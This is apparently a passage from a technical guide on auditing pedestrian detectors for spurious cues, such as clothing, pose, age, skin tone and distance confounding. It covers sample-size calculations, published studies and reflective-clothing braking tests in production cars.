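| Shape | Pose, carried objects, hidden legs | Speed, crowding, viewing direction | The same dummy with its arms or legs in a new position |
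| Context | Standing in the carriageway, pushing a stroller | Distance, occlusion, time of day | The same figure on another surface, with a sham edit as control |
| Image position and size | Body height, slope of the road | Distance, number of pixels | The same scene from a tilted or raised camera |
| Motion (radar) | Standing or walking | Pose, place in the road | The same dummy, moving and still, at one spot |

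A simple way to rank candidate attributes is to multiply how often the vehicle meets the attribute, how much it might raise the miss rate, and how likely a miss is to lead to a serious collision. The following figures are invented.

| Attribute | Encounters per million pedestrians | Possible extra misses | Chance that a miss leads to a serious collision | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
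| Patterned coat | 50,000 | 2% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Reflective strips at night | 500 | 50% | 2% | 5 |
| Standing in the carriageway | 2,000 | 20% | 5% | 20 |

The patterned coat ranks first by exposure but last by the product, because most people in patterned coats are on the pavement, where the vehicle would pass them safely even if it failed to detect them. The extra misses are guesses until someone runs the test, so the calculation is worth repeating with a high and a low value. In this example, carriageway cases stay ahead of reflective strips unless their extra misses fall below 5%.

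### When distance looks like clothing

Auditors who only split existing results by attribute can blame the wrong one. For example, a detector might miss 5% of near pedestrians and 40% of far ones, whatever they wear. If the recordings show people in high-visibility clothing mainly on fast roads, where many of them are far from the camera, the detector will miss them more often and the clothing will appear to be the cause.

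| Clothing | Near | Far | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 100 | 45 + 40 = 85 | 8.5% |
| High-visibility | 100 | 100 | 5 + 40 = 45 | 22.5% |

Clothing has no effect on the miss rate here, but the overall rate is nearly three times as high for people in high-visibility clothing. This gap comes from distance, a confounder that affects the miss rate and differs between the groups. Comparing the groups separately at each distance removes the false gap. If the tester wants a single miss rate for each group, both rates need to use the same mix of distances. With equal weights for near and far, each group has a miss rate of 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40%, or 22.5%.

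Confounding can also hide a real fault. If a third group consisted entirely of near pedestrians and the detector missed 8% of them, that group would appear slightly safer than the plain group, which has an overall miss rate of 8.5%. But its miss rate would be three points higher than the rate for near pedestrians in the plain group.

Matching on distance leaves other differences, such as light, occlusion and pose. Each further match also leaves fewer people to compare.

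### How many people a comparison needs

The usual approximation for the number of cases n in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The constant z₁ is 1.96 if the tester accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of finding a gap that does exist. To tell 10% from 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 per group. To tell 10% from 12.5%, each group needs about 2,500.

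These cases have to be independent, but neighbouring video frames are correlated. If each person appears in m frames and the results for the same person have correlation ρ, the number of frames needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 frames per person and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 10.5, so matching 680 independent cases takes 7,140 frames of 357 people. Similarities between people filmed on the same drive raise the number further.

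Interventions need fewer people because each figure serves as its own comparison. Suppose a detector finds 6% of all figures only before a change of clothing and 1% only after it. The miss rate rises by five points, as in the first example, but the standard calculation for paired results gives a required sample of only about 220 figures, each tested twice.

Auditing more attributes also produces more false alarms. An audit of 20 harmless attributes at the 5% level will produce one on average, so any gap it finds should be tested again on new data.

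### Age and skin tone

The best-known audits of pedestrian detectors split results by demographic group. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two annotators labelled sex and age, and the skin-tone labels came with one American dataset. The table gives miss rates averaged over the detectors.

| Comparison | First group (%) | Second group (%) | Gap (points) |
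|---|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 43.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| Women and men | 21.5 | 20.3 | 1.2 |
| Women and men at night | 36.6 | 33.2 | 3.4 |
| Lighter and darker skin | 30.2 | 29.7 | 0.4 |

All eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults. Li and colleagues suggest that size may be the reason, since both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. The gap persisted when they randomly removed up to 80% of the adults, so the unequal numbers of adults and children alone do not explain it. This test does not address the box-size explanation, because random removal leaves the mix of heights and distances among adults unchanged.

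Pathiraja and colleagues provide some support for that explanation. In the CARLA simulator, their detector was less confident about child-sized pedestrians than about larger ones, but the difference disappeared among pedestrians close to the car. They judged closeness by the area of the bounding box, so they were really comparing children and adults who filled a similar share of the image.

Whether to match children and adults on bounding-box height depends on the purpose of the audit. Matching on distance alone measures the extra risk to a child on the road, because it includes the disadvantage of the child's smaller image. Matching on box height removes that disadvantage, which helps a developer choose a repair. If the gap between children and adults then vanishes, a sharper camera might help more than additional pictures of children. But that result would not mean that children are as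 safe as adults, because they still appear smaller at the same distance.

The average skin-tone gap is less reassuring than it looks because opposite results partly cancel out. Three general object detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. Three pedestrian detectors missed people with darker skin more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, but not significantly. The data include 2,724 people with lighter skin and 789 with darker skin. For a detector that misses about 30% of people, samples of this size have at least an 80% chance of revealing a gap only if it is about five points or more. Pathiraja and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper, titled *Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street*, but the current figures do not support that title.

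Pathiraja and colleagues found that their skin-tone result depended on which images they included. They tested DETR, a transformer-based detector, on FACET, a collection of photographs with detailed labels for people. DETR detected people with the lightest skin most often and those with the darkest skin least often. When they kept only images in which everyone labelled had the same skin tone, DETR did better on darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. They suspect that the other people in an image affect the result, though the filter may also have changed the mix of scenes. In the simulator, skin tone made little difference, but they had only one character for each skin tone.

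Small samples can also make a gap seem to disappear. Li and colleagues report that three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer had a significant age gap in rain, but the average gap was nearly the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3). The miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the comparison included only 20 children. The gap probably lost significance because the rainy images contained too few children, not because detection became fairer.

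Age, sex and skin tone are good attributes for finding out who bears the risk, but poor ones for identifying which cue the detector relies on. A detector cannot observe someone's sex, for example, only things that may go with it, such as height, hair and clothing. The larger gap at night could come from any of these.

### Pose and carried objects

Pose is closer to a visual cue. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, calculated pose from labelled joints for 194,909 pedestrians in European street images and tested eight detectors. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or a knee bent, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for people with a bent elbow. The miss rate for side views was three points higher than for front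 views and 6.3 points higher than for back views, which matters because people crossing the road usually appear side-on.

The detectors found people with a bent elbow more reliably, which might surprise an engineer who expects detectors to rely on a standard upright outline. Perhaps bent arms and spread legs make a figure easier to tell from a post. People who hold a phone or push a cart usually have a bent elbow, but the label is only a rough stand-in for carried objects because it also includes people who are just gesturing. It also doesn't record whether a suitcase hides the legs, so an audit of carried objects needs its own labels.

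Khoshkdahan and colleagues checked that size did not explain the gaps by repeating the analysis on pedestrians taller than 110 pixels. The average gaps changed by at most about 1.4 points, and none reversed. Occlusion could still contribute. Hiding a lower-body joint raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. If people with their legs together were about 32 percentage points more likely to have their legs hidden, perhaps because they were waiting in a crowd, that alone could produce the 6.8-point gap.

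The occlusion figures do not show that legs are the most important cue either. When a knee is hidden, a parked car is often covering half the body, including the point where the person meets the ground. When an eye is hidden, the person may only be looking away, because the labels also count joints as hidden when the person's own body blocks them. A fairer test would cover equal areas of the legs, torso and head in the same images.

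With nearly 195,000 pedestrians, even trivial gaps are statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, which measures the size of a gap regardless of the number of people:

h = 2 × |arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂|.

For miss rates of 10% and 15%, the effect size h is about 0.15. The average for leg position was 0.16, below the study's 0.2 threshold for a medium effect. A small average effect can still matter if the people affected are about to cross the road.

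### Reflective clothing in production cars

Clothing is an attribute testers can change while keeping everything else the same, and two American organisations have done so with cars on sale. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, describe tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Three 2023 cars drove at 40 km/h in the dark towards an adult dummy on a crossing. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers recognise a person's movement.

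The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each condition, and the table shows these figures for the Honda and the Mazda with dipped headlights. Lux is a unit of illumination, and US federal guidance recommends 20 lux for crossings.

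| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The most informative comparison is between black clothing with and without strips. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% before reaching the dummy in plain black, but did not brake when the dummy wore strips. The car, the dummy and the lighting were the same, so the strips very probably caused the failure. However, each condition had at most three runs in each of two crossing directions, and the percentages for white clothing vary enough to suggest that chance had a large effect.

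Even a failure this clear shows only that the system is sensitive to an attribute, not which cue was responsible. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the system may have seen the strips as separate segments rather than as a whole person, but they say the reason is unclear. Overexposure and a shortage of such clothing in the training data are other possible explanations. Kidd and Spivey also warn that standard test dummies may encourage manufacturers to design systems too narrowly around them, in which case the dummy's familiar look would itself be a shortcut. The fault may also lie outside the camera network, because braking depends on tracking software, a set of braking rules and sometimes a radar as well.

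Further tests could narrow this down. Matt white strips in the same places would break up the outline without the glare. Reflective patches away from the joints would keep the glare but change the pattern. If the manufacturer also recorded the detector's output, the recording would show whether the network failed to detect the dummy or a later stage did not act on the detection.

In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), AAA, the American motoring association, tested four newer cars with a dummy dressed in the fluorescent and reflective shirt and trousers that road workers wear. The clothing did not make the cars worse at avoiding the dummy by day. The table gives the number of night runs, out of five, in which each car avoided the dummy.

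| Car | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 | 5 |

The Accord braked in three of the five runs with ordinary clothing and in none with high-visibility clothing. If clothing made no difference, all three braking runs would still fall in the ordinary-clothing group by chance one time in twelve. The result is more convincing alongside the IIHS tests of another Honda. By day, the Accord stopped for the same high-visibility outfit in all five runs, so the outfit prevents braking only in combination with darkness or headlights. An audit that tested clothing only by day, and darkness only with ordinary clothing, would have missed this combination.

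### Searches for cues that nobody listed

A list depends on what its compilers think of. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automate part of this work for models that answer questions about images. A language model proposes up to 32 things that often appear with an object, and an object detector then ranks the available images by how clearly each thing is present. The method asks the model under test whether it can see the object in the top-ranked and bottom-ranked images. The difference in its accuracy is the gap for that cue:

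gap = accuracy with the cue − accuracy without it.

One model, Llama-3.2, recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported hydrants that weren't there seven times as often in street scenes as in random images. A pedestrian detector might behave similarly around crossings or strollers.

The search is designed to discard cues that an object detector would struggle to find, such as sunlight, and cues that are part of the object, such as the screen of a laptop. For pedestrians, this could exclude low sun, headlight glare and perhaps reflective strips. The search would also miss height in the image and Doppler velocity, because they are not objects. Hosseini and colleagues say they aim to find strong cues reliably rather than to find all cues.

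The two groups of images also differ in more than the cue. For example, a warehouse may be darker than a street. A gap therefore only identifies a cue to test with an intervention such as object removal. The method also reports the largest gap for each object, which chance tends to inflate. If 32 cues had no effect and their measured gaps were independent, each with a standard error of three points, the largest gap would average about six points. Hosseini and colleagues compare their gaps with a random baseline to guard against this.

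Slice discovery starts from the network's errors instead of a list of cues. It represents each test image by the internal features of a pretrained model, looks for groups of similar images with a high error rate, and tries to describe what the images in each group share. Hosseini and colleagues note that one such method needs extra labels for every image and another needs a person to select possible descriptions. Slice discovery can also find only groups that the test data contain. Six people wearing reflective strips at night, for example, would be too few to form a reliable group, even if the detector missed all six.

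*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches for shortcuts without using named attributes. It looks for directions in a classifier's internal features that lead it to give the same answer for inputs of different classes. If a network calls both a pedestrian and a signpost "person", for example, the features they share might encode the pavement under both. The method can capture cues that are hard to describe, such as the values of particular pixels. But test drivers cannot look for a direction in feature space, so someone still has to examine the images that score highly in that direction and guess what they have in common. The search also needs images on which the network makes mistakes that reveal its shortcuts.

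These searches will all miss an attribute that never varies in the data. If every recording comes from the same camera height, for example, there are no images from other heights to compare. Only someone who knows how the sensor works, or where the manufacturer plans to mount it, is likely to add such an attribute to the audit list.

### Repair and retest

Reducing a model's reliance on one cue can increase its reliance on another. In one dataset from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), a car's type correlates with both the background and a second object in the scene. Methods that made an image classifier less dependent on one of these cues often made it more dependent on the other.

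For example, a hypothetical detector adds 2 points for a human figure, 2 for pavement and 1 for a nearby crossing, and reports a pedestrian at 4 points or more. It misses people in the carriageway, who score 3 at a crossing and 2 elsewhere. The developers add pictures of people in the carriageway, nearly all of them at crossings. Training can fit these pictures by raising the crossing to 2 points. The detector then finds people using a crossing and passes a test on similar pictures, but it still misses everyone who crosses elsewhere. It also reports a signpost on the pavement beside a crossing as a person, because pavement and crossing now add up to 4 points without a human figure.

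A retest after a repair should cover every attribute in the original audit, including false detections, and use people and streets that were not used in the repair. Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained YOLOv12-S, a general object detector, on pedestrian images. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, its overall miss rate fell from 62.0% to 56.8%. The gap for leg position fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, and the gap for elbows fell from 7.7 to 4.3. But the gap between side and back views rose from 7.7 to 11.5 points, and the gap between side and front views rose from 4.7 to 7.2. A retest limited to arms and legs would have missed the growing disadvantage for people seen from the side.
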